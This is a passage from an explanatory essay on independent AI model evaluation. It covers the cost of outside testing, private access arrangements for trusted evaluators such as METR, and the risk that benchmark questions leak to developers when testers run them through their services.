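Outside testing takes staff time and money, and a single run of a hard benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Scale AI argued that a developer could save effort by testing a model once and sharing the results with a network of government institutes. But every institute would then rely on the same test, so any fault in it would affect them all. A cheaper compromise is to share the routine tests and pay for independent ones where an error would matter most. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders could pay for access to current models, since academics may otherwise have to test older ones.

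Security is a harder objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information, such as details of compute and training, could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to share this information privately with trusted evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. It is developing three levels of access, so that a narrow investigation does not require the same trust as METR's. Private access protects secrets better than publication would, but a person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks. Outsiders who have to take METR's word for a compute figure still have less evidence for it than those who can repeat the calculation.

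More testing also exposes more test questions, because a tester who uses a developer's service sends it every question. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit of 255 studies of ChatGPT, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark items to the models within a year. Evaluators can ask the developer not to store their questions or train on them, but then they have to rely on another of its assurances. Holding back some questions for a single use is safer and allows a later check for contamination.
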